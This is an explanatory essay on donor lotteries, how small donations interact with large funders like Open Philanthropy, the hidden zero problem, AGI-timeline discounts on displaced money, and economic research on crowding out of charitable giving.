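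A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* accepted the case for the individual donor but wasn't sure that lotteries improve giving as a whole, since one winner might allocate the money worse than the entrants would have separately. If nobody does more research, a lottery and separate giving are equal in expectation, because each entrant's chosen charity receives the same amount on average. But a lottery concentrates the money: twenty donors might have funded twenty projects where the winner funds two, which is a real drawback if the projects are small.

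Lotteries also mean that fewer people practise choosing grants. Someone who enters every year at odds of 1 in 100 may never choose one, while someone who gives directly chooses every year and can see the results. A donor could keep back a few hundred dollars for practice and put the rest into the lottery. This would teach them something about charities, but not much about interviewing founders or negotiating a grant. They would learn more about those skills by helping a friend who had won.

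An organisation can hire people if a small donor promises to keep giving $5,000 every year, but a lottery entrant can't make that promise. A winner could spread a $100,000 pot over twenty annual gifts of $5,000, but the organisation can't plan for this before the draw. If it depends on a few loyal donors, they could hold a lottery among themselves on the understanding that most of the pot will still go to it. Otherwise they should probably continue to give directly.

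Donors may also miss the small funding gaps that Cotton-Barratt had in mind. A large pot doesn't help much when a friend needs only a month's rent to finish a useful project, and a donor-advised fund can't pay the friend at all. Shulman thought lotteries were least attractive to donors who use local knowledge to supply a large part of a small budget. These donors can set aside enough money for such gaps and enter a lottery with the rest.

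### When donors get rich together

*Counterfactual Giving* applies risk neutrality to the donor's own income. A software engineer earns $100,000 a year and has a 25% chance of receiving another $100,000 if their company goes public. If they give 10% of their income in either case, they donate $12,500 on average. They could instead give nothing if the company stays private and about $59,000 if it goes public. This raises the average donation by 18%, to about $14,700, without changing the engineer's expected wellbeing, because they give only when they can easily spare the money.

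That plan assumes a dollar does the same good in either case. But the year the engineer's company goes public may be a good year for other donors too, a point Tomasik takes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Charities tend to have more money when markets do well, so an extra dollar does less good then. Even a donor who gives a tiny share of the field's money can't ignore diminishing returns if that money rises and falls with everyone else's.

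Suppose the stock market will either double or halve, with equal probability, and the field's funding will do the same. Under logarithmic returns, a dollar will then do half as much good as it does today if the market doubles, and twice as much if it halves. A donor who puts $1,000 into shares ends up with either $2,000 or $500, and in both cases the gift does as much good as $1,000 does today. A donor who keeps the $1,000 in cash does as much good as either $500 or $2,000 would today, which averages $1,250. Cash therefore does more good in expectation, even though the shares have an expected value of $1,250.

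A donor lottery doesn't have this problem, because the beacon's number is unrelated to the market. In this example, a lottery ticket does as much expected good as cash, minus the small loss calculated earlier, plus whatever the winner gains from research.

Real donations don't follow the market so exactly. Tomasik cites figures from the 2008–09 crash, when the market fell by 38%, donations to Yale by 28% and individual donations to MIT by 32%. He doubts the effect is large, because the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly for a charity than for a person, and he thinks altruists should still take much more risk than most investors. Christiano also favoured risky assets, because shares have historically outperformed safe investments by enough to make up for the correlation.

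The economist Philip Trammell argues for more caution. Suppose a cause's donors would collectively do best with 60% of their money in ordinary shares and 40% in bonds, and that start-ups rise and fall with the market twice as sharply as ordinary shares. If founders in the group already hold 30% of its wealth in start-ups, the group has all the market risk it wants, so everyone else should hold bonds. A small donor who buys shares because their own portfolio is too small to matter overlooks what the other donors own.

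One critic replied that share prices in rich countries have little to do with the cost of helping people in poor ones, and that returns fall slowly because a donor can always move to another household in need. Trammell had granted that the link is probably weaker for global poverty. His argument is stronger in a small field that depends on a few fortunes from one industry, because a fall in share prices directly reduces the field's budget.

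Risks that differ between donors are easier to justify. Tomasik considers two altruists who could each join a start-up with a 3% chance of earning them $10 million. If they join the same start-up, the chance that at least one of them earns the money is 3%. If they join separate and unrelated ones, it is 5.9%. When the first $10 million matters much more to the cause than the second, they should join different start-ups.

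### Caring whether your own gift works

Some people dislike the idea that their own donation might achieve nothing, even when they accept the arithmetic. *Counterfactual Giving* says its author doesn't feel this way about charity. The author would accept a gamble with a 70% chance of doubling the effect of a lifetime's donations and a 30% chance of wiping it out, but would refuse the same gamble with a pension. The paper notes that philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes are rational or moral.

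Lara Buchak is the best-known defender of the view that a rational person may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Under her theory, people can discount the probability of doing better than the worst case, for example by squaring it. A 1 in 100 chance of directing $100,000 then counts as 1 in 10,000, so a $1,000 lottery ticket is worth only $10 to the donor, and no plausible amount of research would make up the difference.

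But this calculation includes only the good that the donor personally brings about. If 100 donors with $1,000 each hold a lottery, and any winner would do research that makes the money 20% more effective, charities receive $100,000 that does as much good as $120,000 would have done otherwise. This happens whoever wins, so the people these charities help face no extra risk. The only uncertainty is which donor decides where the money goes. If all 100 refuse to enter because each wants to be sure of making a difference, they give up the extra good.

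Hilary Greaves and her co-authors have argued that a desire to make a difference, combined with risk aversion, can conflict with wanting the world to be better. A donor who is risk-averse about the state of the world, rather than about their own impact, has much less reason to avoid lotteries. They may still prefer a proven charity to a speculative one, and if they win, they can give the whole pot to a proven one.

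### What the winners did

Eighteen people entered the first lottery, which Christiano ran from his own donor-advised fund. According to *Donor lottery details* (Christiano 2017), they gave $45,650 in total, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. He had planned to top the pot up to $100,000 and keep 1% for taking on the risk, but he limited it to what the entrants had given and dropped the fee. The winner could still bet double or nothing to reach $100,000. Organising the lottery took him three or four hours.

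Christiano also found that people had more trouble paying into his fund than giving to a popular charity. He recommended that future entrants instead use the exchange that Shulman proposed to make with a foundation by email. The organiser would agree beforehand to reduce a donation they were already making.

Tim Telleen-Lawton won the lottery, having put in $5,050 for an 11% chance. In *Donor Lottery Debrief* (Telleen-Lawton, 2020), he reports giving $25,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in 2017 and $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting, a project to help governments respond to Covid-19, in 2020. With his original $5,000, he would have spent a couple of hours choosing among organisations he already knew. With the pot, he looked for projects that would do something noticeably different because of his money, though he doesn't say how many hours that took.

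The Czech group used the grant to hire its first full-time employee. Telleen-Lawton believes the group would otherwise have hired someone at least eight months later, and that the early start helped it win larger grants from other funders. He based the estimate on conversations with Jan Kulveit, one of the group's leaders. He had learned of the group when it hosted workshops for the Center for Applied Rationality, where he later worked, and he counts the leaders who joined the center's instructor training as a sign of success. So everyone who judged the grant had some connection to it. The basic claim is still believable, because the group said it needed $20,000 to pay someone for a year.

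The grant to Epidemic Forecasting is harder to judge. Telleen-Lawton thought the project would probably achieve nothing but was an excellent gamble, and he committed the money quickly because its team was already deciding how many forecasters and engineers to hire. Within a few months, a Vox article had cited the project's research, and drug companies had shortlisted it to help design vaccine trials. He doesn't claim that it changed any government's decisions.

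Telleen-Lawton took more than three years to spend the money. He had become unwilling to support well-known organisations that seemed able to get what they needed from Open Philanthropy, and he thought the delay might have been a significant drawback. He estimated that an ordinary index fund would have earned at least $5,000 more in the meantime, which is over a tenth of the original pot and far more than the lottery lost to diminishing returns. He thought his biggest mistake was failing to tell people that he was looking for projects.

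Less is public about later winners. Adam Gleave won $100,000 in the 2017–18 lottery and published a report on his grants. An anonymous donor won $500,000 a year later and was still deciding how to spend it in December 2019. In early 2020, Echo Nolan won $100,000 and Elizabeth Barnes won $500,000. AnonymousEAForumAccount wrote in 2025 that no winner had published an account since the 2018–19 lottery. Larks commented in reply that a winner's research can improve the grants even if nobody else reads it. That is true, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without published accounts. Nobody seems to have compared any winner's grants with what the other entrants would have funded.

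The lotteries grew for a while and then shrank. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page lists pots of $2 million in January 2022 and January 2023, then a single pot of $100,000 in 2024 and one of $200,000 in 2025. The organisers were short of guarantors by the end. For the 2025 draw, Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024), in *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, appealed for new guarantors and said they would probably offer bigger pots if they found enough money. The 21 entrants gave $108,577.65, so the guarantor had almost a 50% chance of winning, but an anonymous donor won.

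That was Giving What We Can's last lottery. Its *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) counts 16 lotteries since 2018, with total winnings of $4.7 million. The advertised pots total more, about $7.4 million, presumably because the guarantor won some draws. The organisation stopped running lotteries to concentrate on its pledge, and in April 2025 it was in early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about handing them over.

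When someone asked in December 2025 about another draw, Buonanno said that Giving What We Can wouldn't run one and suggested that interested people could organise their own, as they had the first time. There doesn't appear to be a public donor lottery in 2026, so a donor who wants to enter one will probably have to find the other entrants.

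## The view that large funders leave little for small donors to add

A lottery winner with $100,000 still has to find a good project that a foundation with billions hasn't already paid for. Some people think that such projects are rare and that a small gift to a well-known charity changes very little.

The two sides debated this view in November 2021. Todd estimated that about $50 billion was committed to effective altruism, and he had heard from several people who weren't sure their donations would still do any good. He wrote *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* to reassure them. One commenter found the post too "feel good" and asked for a more troubled one. Another EA Forum user then criticized Todd's position in a self-described "red team", a deliberate attempt to find the weaknesses in a view.

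### A dilemma for the small donor

The critic asks two questions about any charity in Open Philanthropy's fields. If Open Philanthropy doesn't fund the charity, why should a donor with less time and information think it's a good idea? And if Open Philanthropy does fund it, why give it more?

The first question has some force because the foundation doesn't depend on its own staff for ideas. In business, most of the smartest people work for somebody else and keep what they know from competitors, but people who want a charity funded have every reason to tell the foundation about it. If the critic discovered a promising charity, they would write it up on the forum and ask for feedback instead of donating.

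Todd had said that donors could usefully spend another $1 billion on CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against future pandemics. The critic asks why Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for it. Perhaps its staff were still evaluating the programme, and small donors could fill the gap in the meantime. But if the staff take a year and then fund it in full, an earlier gift only brings the work forward by up to a year. The critic also doubts that an outsider should settle in five minutes a question that takes professionals much longer.

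Todd favoured work on AI safety and pandemics partly because the rest of society neglects it. The critic agrees that it does, but a donor needs to know whether the foundations that do care have left the work underfunded. The donor would have to show that an organisation is short of money, that more money would let it do more or better work, and that no existing large donor will provide that money.

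Asking the large donor may not settle this, because a foundation that wants other people to keep giving has a reason to be vague. They may stop once they learn that it will cover a charity's needs. Open Philanthropy had said that it typically avoids providing more than half of an organisation's funding. If that limit constrains its grant, every extra $100 from other donors lets it give another $100. The critic also gives a more pessimistic reading, in which the charity can use only a fixed amount and the foundation or another small donor will supply it anyway, so a gift to the charity is in effect a gift to GiveWell, or even to Moskovitz.

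Some charities get more than half their money from one funder. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding* draws on its author's experience at charities that often received 80% or more of their money from a single funder. A gift's effect at such a charity depends mostly on how that funder responds.

The critic offers all this as a default view, which evidence about a particular charity could overturn.

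### Three models of a foundation

Todd argued that funging does little harm because the foundation can spend the freed money elsewhere. The critic asks whether it would, and considers three possible limits on how much a foundation gives.

The foundation may have a fixed yearly budget. Suppose it gives away $100 million a year, starting with the best grants and working down the list until the money runs out. If a donor's gift frees $5,000 of that budget, the foundation can go $5,000 further down the list this year. As Todd says, the gift then does about as much good per dollar as the foundation's marginal spending.

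By contrast, a foundation with a fixed bar funds every project above it, whatever the total cost. Freeing $5,000 doesn't lift any other project over the bar, so the foundation keeps the money.

Or the foundation may be short of staff time. It would fund any excellent project its staff had examined, but they can examine only so many, and another $5,000 wouldn't let them examine more. The critic finds this the most plausible of the three explanations. Todd himself wrote that research and grantmaking capacity hadn't caught up with the available money. A shortage of researchers might explain why GiveWell misses a new charity, but not why it would give too little to the Against Malaria Foundation, which it already recommends. So the critic accepts that a donor might do good by supporting something the foundation hasn't noticed, but sees no point in giving more to its existing grantees.

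A small gift therefore frees useful money only if the foundation has a fixed budget. The critic doubted that Open Philanthropy did, because Todd estimated that donors in the movement were giving away only about 1% of their capital a year. The critic used a total of $46 billion, so 1% would be $460 million a year, while a 5% return would add $2.3 billion. A fund with that much unspent money isn't rejecting good projects because it lacks $5,000.

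If other donors covered a charity's whole budget, a foundation short of time could still benefit, since its staff could study another charity instead. A commenter on Todd's post raised this possibility but thought it unlikely, because Open Philanthropy usually supplied most of the budget of the charities in question.

### The hidden zero problem

Academics had already made a similar argument about global health charities. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, treat the good done by a donated dollar as the product of three factors:

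good per dollar donated = (good per unit of activity) × (activity per dollar of budget) × (budget per dollar donated)

Suppose a clinic averts 20 deaths a year and costs $100,000 a year to run. The first two factors multiply to 20/100,000, or one death averted per $5,000. The third factor is one if a $5,000 gift raises the charity's budget by $5,000, and a half if it raises the budget by $2,500. Now suppose a group of billionaires has decided to top the charity up to $2 million a year, however much other people give. The gift doesn't raise the budget at all, so the third factor is zero, and so is the whole product, however good the clinics are.

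Budolfson and Spears call this a hidden zero because a charity can rank highest on the other factors even when a donation to it achieves nothing. A factor can also be negative, making the gift harmful, as would happen if news of the gift led other donors to withdraw more than it was worth.

Budolfson and Spears make a claim only about the expected effect of one ordinary person's donation and that person's reason to give. Their argument doesn't imply that the charity should close or change its work.

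The expected effect is exactly zero only if the donor is certain that the billionaires will fill the gap. If there is a 10% chance that they won't, the $5,000 gift averts a tenth of a death on average. Large funders also don't always behave like the billionaires in the example. Under Good Ventures' 2015 splitting policy, for instance, the third factor was close to one. But a donor can't determine that factor from the charity's own record, and the funder can change its policy the following year.

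The formula covers only what the gift does through the charity. To get the full effect, we have to add what the billionaires do with the money they save. Let b be the share of the gift that raises the charity's budget, and v the good that a dollar does there. Let s be the share of the saved money that the large funder eventually spends on good causes, and w the good that a dollar does in that use. Each donated dollar then achieves

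b × v + (1 − b) × s × w

When the top-up is certain, b is zero and the gift is worth s × w. It is worthless only if the funder never spends the savings or spends them on something useless. If the funder spends them on a yacht, for example, the donor has in effect helped to pay for it. The fixed bar and shortage of time that the critic cites are reasons to think s is low, at least for the next few years.

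### Todd's reply

Todd replied to the red team in a comment, saying that the fixed bar came closest to describing Open Philanthropy, but that the bar isn't really fixed. Most large donors intend to give away a certain portion of their wealth unless the opportunities become very poor. They set the bar according to how much good they expect their final dollar to do, so when more money arrives they lower it and fund more, though this may take several years.

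He illustrated this with invented figures for a cause such as AI safety:

| Money spent | Units of good per dollar |
|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1,000 |
| Next $10 billion | 100 |
| Next $100 billion | 10 |
| Next $1,000 billion | 2 |

The first three rows each produce a total of 1,000 billion units, but each row takes ten times as much money as the one before. This is roughly the logarithmic pattern Shulman assumed.

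If the existing donors have $10 billion, their first $1 billion produces 1,000 billion units and the other $9 billion produces 900 billion. That averages 190 units per dollar, and their bar is 100. If small donors then add $1 million between them, that money produces 100 units per dollar, because there is still room in the second row. This is about half the existing donors' average, but the same as those donors get from their own marginal dollar.

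Suppose instead that another very large donor brings $10 billion. The first $1 billion uses up the second row and produces 100 billion units, and the remaining $9 billion goes to the third row and produces 90 billion. The new donor averages 19 units per dollar, a tenth of the first group's average, but Todd thinks the donation is still well worth making.

The bar has fallen to 10, so a small donor who arrives after the second fortune does a tenth as much good as one who arrived before it. Todd's figures therefore support the claim that large funders have made small gifts less valuable, but not the further claim that small gifts have become worthless.

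He also shows why it may not matter whether a gift adds to a foundation's grants or displaces them. Suppose a foundation plans to give away $10 billion evenly over ten years, and small donors have another $1 billion to give. The best plan is then to spend $1.1 billion a year. The small donors could add $100 million every year. Or they could give the whole $1 billion in the first year, in which case the foundation should give only $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. The cause gets the same money on the same schedule either way, as long as the foundation notices and adjusts its plans.

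Todd thus concedes part of the hidden zero argument. He agrees that a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation probably doesn't buy more nets, but he thinks it adds to what GiveWell's donors can spend over the long run. He says Open Philanthropy declined to fund CEPI because it expected to find opportunities 10 to 100 times better in the coming years. So CEPI could be below Open Philanthropy's bar and still do a lot of good with extra money.

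He didn't expect the bar to fall near zero. Raising everyone above the extreme poverty line might cost $100 billion a year, and he thought donors would need about 50 times their current capital to use up all the opportunities as good as giving cash to poor households. Another participant put the movement's sustainable spending at perhaps $2.5 billion a year, or 0.003% of the $80 trillion world economy. It would be surprising if that were enough to pay for every effective way of helping people.

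### Whether the bar moves and the money goes out

A gift of $1 million adds 0.01% to a $10 billion fund, and no foundation will recalculate its bar for that. GiveWell's bar is a round number, eight times its benchmark, so the great majority of small gifts won't change it. A risk-neutral donor needn't worry about this if the foundation reviews its finances from time to time, because small gifts together will sometimes lead it to lower its bar. But if the foundation spends whatever its staff can handle and never considers how much money it has in total, the extra money may have no effect until the founders' final years.

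Todd thought the right rate of spending was perhaps 5% a year rather than 1%, and expected Open Philanthropy's grants to grow several times over in the following decade. That prediction looks good so far. The Good Ventures money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 was roughly 4% of the foundation's and Moskovitz's reported combined assets. This greatly weakens the critic's main evidence that freed money would sit idle, which was the low rate of spending.

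The reserves also proved less dependable than either side had assumed. Part of Todd's total came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose pledge one commenter on Todd's post put at $24 billion. FTX collapsed a year later. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* appeared in July 2023. Todd had suggested that small donors could save some money as insurance, in case effective altruism proved to be a fad and stopped attracting rich supporters. A donor who stopped giving or saving in 2021 because billionaires would cover everything would have been relying partly on Bankman-Fried's fortune.

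One reader disputed Todd's explanation for the delay. Waiting can make sense for malaria nets, because if investments grow by 7% a year and incomes in the poorest countries by only 2%, a donor might do about 5% more good by giving next year. But the reader couldn't see why AI safety would become ten times easier to fund well within a few years, when private spending on AI research was growing by 27% a year. In the formula, money that the foundation spends after the decisive period has a w close to zero for that cause, even if the foundation keeps its promise to give everything away.

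### When research groups hire in steps

Todd's reply also assumes that the value of extra money falls gradually. A commenter on his post doubted this, because a charity may not find anyone else nearly as good as its last hire. Todd answered that organisations can nearly always find something useful to do with 1% more. Even if one can't, an extra $1,000 spread across the roughly $400 million a year that donors in the movement were giving should do about as much good as the last $1,000 did.

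Todd answered that organisations can nearly always find something useful to do with 1% more funding. Even if one group can't, an extra $1,000 spread across the roughly $400 million a year that donors in the movement were giving should do about as much good as the last $1,000 did.

A small gift may be the one that completes a salary, so the size of the salary isn't a problem in itself. But suppose the last good hire did work worth ten times the salary, and the next candidate would do work worth only twice as much as the salary. The expected value of a $5,000 gift is then $10,000 instead of $50,000. Risk neutrality doesn't help, because the next candidate is a worse use of money.

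The group might put the gift towards next year's salaries instead of hiring the weaker candidate. It would then need $5,000 less from its main funder next year, so the gift would still displace the funder's money, but a year later.

The commenter accepted Todd's answer for global health but not for fields that mainly produce research and spend most of their money on salaries. If donors already support everyone who would do more good than harm in AI safety research, no other group in the field can make better use of the money. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as paying part-time staff for more hours or buying more computing power. How sharply the value of additional donations drops depends on how many good applicants each field has, and neither Todd nor the commenter gave data on this.

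Jumps in the value of money can also work in the donor's favour. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises the assumption that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one. If two farmers need to move a rock that is too heavy for either alone, the first to push achieves nothing until the second joins in, but both are needed. Campaigns against harmful customs can work the same way. Footbinding lasted a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A donor who judged such a campaign by its latest results would see almost no effect until just before it succeeded.

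So a funder's last $1,000 is a poor guide to the next $1,000 at an organisation whose results come in jumps. Côté and Steuwer argue that we rarely know where the tipping point is for such campaigns, and so can't calculate a reliable expected value. This is a problem for Todd, who infers what a small gift will do from what the large funder's last grant did, and equally for the sceptic, since the next dollar could be worth far more.

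Walsh (2025) studied how 567 US nonprofits used the $5 billion that the billionaire MacKenzie Scott gave them between 2020 and 2022, an average of almost $9 million each. Within two years, the recipients had outspent similar organisations that got nothing by an amount equal to the average gift. They passed on 26% of the new spending as grants to others and divided the rest among their activities in the same proportions as before. Walsh takes the rise in grants as a sign that returns fall as nonprofits grow. This looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop, which fits Todd's view. But the study covers nonprofits in general, and a small research group with a short list of candidates could still run out of good hires.

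In some cases a small donor might do slightly better by topping up a charity's funding than by giving to the foundation. The same commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy might limit its grant to help a charity pass the public support test or depend less on one funder. The next dollar to that charity could then do more good than the foundation's own last dollar. Todd agreed that this was plausible.

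### What the sceptics would do instead

The critic mainly advises people to spend less effort earning money to give away and more on direct work, especially starting ambitious new organisations. A $1 million project that returns ten times its cost does $10 million worth of good, while a $1 billion project that returns five times its cost does $5 billion worth. Donors should prefer the first kind of project when money is scarce, but the critic thinks that when money is plentiful, the movement needs more people who can run the second.

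Todd agreed with much of this. Using numbers he admitted were made up, he put donating to the best causes at about the 98th percentile of things a person might do for the world, and these kinds of work between the 99.5th and 99.9th. He also suggested a better version of the critic's argument. Money and people make each other more useful, so if a movement has too much money for its number of capable workers, extra money becomes less valuable and extra workers become more valuable. He thought the movement could still spend additional billions reasonably well without hiring anyone.

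Another participant tried to estimate what the average career in the movement is worth. If the movement's people were together worth as much as its $46 billion and there were 10,000 of them, the average career would be worth $4.6 million. Someone who gave $10,000 a year for 40 years would donate $400,000. But the calculation assumes that the people are worth as much as the money, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. An average is also little help in predicting whether a particular software engineer would make a good researcher.

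For people who still want to donate, the critic recommends gifts that a large foundation would struggle to make. The easiest to defend is money for somebody the donor knows well, whose ability wouldn't be clear from a grant application. A foundation also has little reason to process a $500 request, which would justify half an hour's work at the $1,000 per staff hour that Shulman estimated for Open Philanthropy. Todd likewise suggested paying for a friend's career change, graduate study or therapy if it would help them work on an important problem.

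These gifts avoid the critic's dilemma, because when Open Philanthropy has never heard of a person, its failure to fund them is no evidence of whether they are worth funding. The donor still needs to judge the friend fairly, which is hard. Todd advises donors who are tempted to spend the money on themselves to ask someone else to check their reasoning.

The critic would also fund strange or embarrassing projects if they pass an ordinary cost-benefit estimate. As a rough test, donors should look harder at a grant if they would hate their parents or employer to hear about it. Todd didn't think that bad publicity ruled out many good grants. The critic also suggests that people with high salaries save until they no longer need to work for money, then do the work they think most important without having to persuade a funder to pay for it.

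## What happens to the money a small gift displaces

A gift to a friend who wants to change careers rarely displaces anyone else's money. Most donors, though, give to organisations that a large funder already knows about, and some share of their gift, f, replaces money the charity would have received anyway. Each dollar they give then achieves

(1 − f) × v + f × s × w

Here v is the good a dollar does at the charity, and w is the good the large funder's marginal dollar does. The formula is the same as the earlier one for the clinic and its billionaires, except that f replaces 1 − b, and s is now the chance that the funder spends the freed money soon enough to matter.

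Suppose v and w are both 1, f is 0.8 and s is 0.5. For every dollar given, the charity's budget rises by 20 cents, and the funder keeps 80 cents it would otherwise have given and can expect to spend 40 cents of that eventually. Each dollar given is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.4, or 0.6, so a $5,000 gift does as much good as a $3,000 gift that displaces nothing.

The two sides would put different numbers into the formula. These are illustrations, since neither side has published such figures:

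| | f | s | v | w | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful donor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Case above | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Sceptic | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 |

The sceptic thinks that nearly all of the gift displaces other money, and that the charity has already made its best hires, so v is low. But most of the disagreement is about s. If the sceptic raised s to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the gift would be worth 0.88, almost as much as the hopeful donor thinks.

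How much f matters depends on how s × w compares with v. Todd's claim that a gift does about as much good whether or not it displaces the funder's money is true when s × w equals v, because f then drops out. Shulman's email to the foundation makes sense when s × w is greater than v, because displacement then makes the gift do more good. The red-team critic thinks s × w is far below v, at least for a funder that has more money than its staff can spend.

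A delay doesn't have to reduce the value of the money. In *How to think about displacing Good Ventures in funding GiveWell Labs?* (2013), written when GiveWell Labs was the research programme that became Open Philanthropy, Shulman thought a donor would probably do better to invest their money and give the next year than to support GiveWell's 2013 picks. Good Ventures was investing most of its money until it knew more, so displacing its money was another way to save. Whether this was better than the donor saving the money directly depended partly on whether donor and foundation might later disagree. On this view w could be well above v, as long as the foundation spends the money before the opportunities disappear.

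### Money that may never be spent

*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* estimates s for one way a funder might run out of time. In its scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, arrives while the funder still has money, and that money is useless from then on.

In the model, a large funder always fills the funding gap of some good charity, so a small gift to that charity displaces the funder's money completely (f = 1). The funder spends only on opportunities as good as that charity (w = v), and these stay equally good every year. It spends the same amount each year until its money runs out after T years. If AGI arrives after t years, the funder will have spent t/T of its money, or all of it if t is greater than T. The small gift keeps that same fraction of its apparent value.

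For example, a funder that would take 20 years to spend all its money will have spent a quarter of it if AGI arrives in 5 years. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 40, the gift keeps (0.25 + 1)/2, or 62.5%, of its value. Using the average of 22.5 years would wrongly suggest no discount. The extra years before a late arrival don't offset an early one, because the funder has nothing left to spend after year 20.

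The author applied the model to Open Philanthropy's spending on global health. Open Philanthropy had written in July 2022 that it should ideally spend 8–10% of the relevant assets each year on charities like those GiveWell recommends, but the author put its historical rate at about 2–5% and gave it roughly a 20% chance of reaching the target. The first row below uses AGI dates from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the second uses earlier dates, for donors who expect AGI sooner:

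| Chance that AGI has arrived | Share of the gift's value that remains |
|---|---|
| 25% by 2029, 50% by 2039 | 55% |
| 25% by 2027, 50% by 2030 | 35% |

A donor who accepts the 55% figure should choose a charity just below the funder's bar, where the gift displaces nothing, unless a charity above the bar is at least about 1.8 times as good. GiveWell's marginal grants are seven or eight times as good as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, so the post suggests that small donors look for charities five to seven times as good as the transfers. The 55% figure would put the lower limit nearer four, but the author thought the true effect was probably smaller than the model implied.

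One commenter objected that the world might change slowly after AGI. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 25% chance that at least 15 years would pass between AGI and explosive economic growth. In a slow transition, the funder could spend its remaining money on something less cost-effective. Including such a transition, with a probability centred on 40%, raised the result by only about five percentage points.

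The result depends more on how the funder treats the freed dollar. In the model, that dollar joins the rest of the fortune, and the funder spends it just as slowly. If the funder adds it to next year's grants instead, the discount almost disappears. Coefficient Giving has committed to funding GiveWell's recommendations through 2028. If those commitments are fixed sums, a gift to a GiveWell charity frees money for other charities on GiveWell's list within a few years, rather than returning it to the foundation's reserves. So a donor who expects AGI soon should discount a gift heavily if it displaces money a foundation is saving, but only slightly if it displaces money a fund is about to spend.

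### When one donor's money replaces another's

Economists usually call displacement "crowding out". Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good* that moving income from one giver to another can leave a charity's budget unchanged. His result helps show what determines f.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each earn $60,000 and support the same charity. Each cares about two things: their own spending, c, and the charity's total budget, G. It makes no difference to them who pays for the charity. If their satisfaction is c × G, each does best by giving until their own spending equals the charity's budget. Calling their incomes y₁ and y₂ and their gifts g₁ and g₂, we have

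y₁ − g₁ = G and y₂ − g₂ = G

Adding these together gives

(y₁ + y₂) − G = 2G, so G = (y₁ + y₂)/3

Ruth and Sam give $20,000 each, so the charity gets $40,000. The last equation contains only their combined income, so moving $10,000 from Sam to Ruth doesn't change the charity's budget. She then gives $30,000 and he gives $10,000, and both still spend $40,000 on themselves.

Warr's proof works the same way for any number of people, even if their tastes differ. Each giver's private spending depends only on prices and the charity's total budget, so individual incomes drop out of the equation when Warr adds up everyone's accounts.

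A government grant might achieve nothing for the same reason. If the government taxes Ruth and Sam $5,000 each and gives the $10,000 to the charity, each gives $5,000 less.

The small donor's situation is slightly different. Suppose Ruth decides to spend $1,000 less on herself and give it to the charity. Sam wants his own spending to match the charity's budget, which is now larger, so he cuts his gift by $500. The charity gains $500, and f is 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that extra gifts achieve nothing, even when all its conditions hold. A foundation with a fixed target for the charity's budget, by contrast, would cut its grant by the full $1,000.

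It also gives no information about w, because Sam spends his $500 on himself, whereas a foundation can give the money to another charity. Warr noted that his analysis doesn't directly cover people who support two or more separate public goods, as most foundations do.

A transfer leaves the charity's budget unchanged only if everyone who loses or gains money is also a giver and nobody loses more than they were giving. If $25,000 moves from Sam to Ruth, he stops giving and lives on $35,000. Ruth, with $85,000, gives $42,500, so the charity's budget rises. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalised the theory in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986) and found that small transfers between contributors don't change how much the charity gets, while larger ones do because they change who contributes. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* show the same result with two donors,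 whose gifts fully offset each other until one of them stops giving.

The assumption that people care only about the total is harder to defend. The economist James Andreoni showed that if people also enjoy the act of giving, a motive he called "warm glow", government money only partly replaces private gifts. He also argued that, without this motive, the share of people who contribute should shrink towards zero in a large economy, which is hard to reconcile with the many people who give to the American Red Cross.

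Donors may also want different things from charities. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, uses these differences to explain why government contributions don't replace private ones dollar for dollar. Someone who gives to a health charity because it works in a particular district may keep giving when a foundation funds the same charity elsewhere.

Other changes to the assumptions have less predictable effects. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result can fail if donors consider how their giving affects the prices of other goods, though a $5,000 donor can safely ignore this. Barbieri and Malueg find that when people don't know each other's incomes, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than dollar for dollar. If it is more, a contribution would leave the charity with less money than before.

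The results of one laboratory test were fairly close to the theory's predictions. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes an experiment in which income was unexpectedly moved between members of a group who could contribute to a shared good. The group's total contribution didn't change, but individuals adjusted their own contributions by less than the theory predicts. Participants could at least respond to the change, while most real donors don't know what a charity's other supporters gave this year.

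### How much crowding out researchers find

Crowding out is hard to measure because the same events can affect every source of a charity's money. After a hurricane, the government and private donors both give more to the Red Cross. Someone who compared only the two totals would conclude that grants attract donations, even if each grant reduced them.

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, dealt with this by predicting government grants and fundraising from outside factors. They used tax returns from 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002, in fields such as housing, food and human services, and compared each charity with itself over time. They estimated these effects of an extra $1,000 in government grants:

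| Change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Charity spends less on fundraising | $137 |
| Donations lost because of that | $772 |
| Extra donations from people responding to the grant itself | $45 |
| Total fall in donations | $727 |

A $1,000 grant leaves the charity $410 better off, because it loses $727 in donations but saves $137 on fundraising. The lost donations offset about 73% of the grant, so f is about 0.73. Donors hardly react to the grant itself, and they give less mainly because the charity asks them for less.

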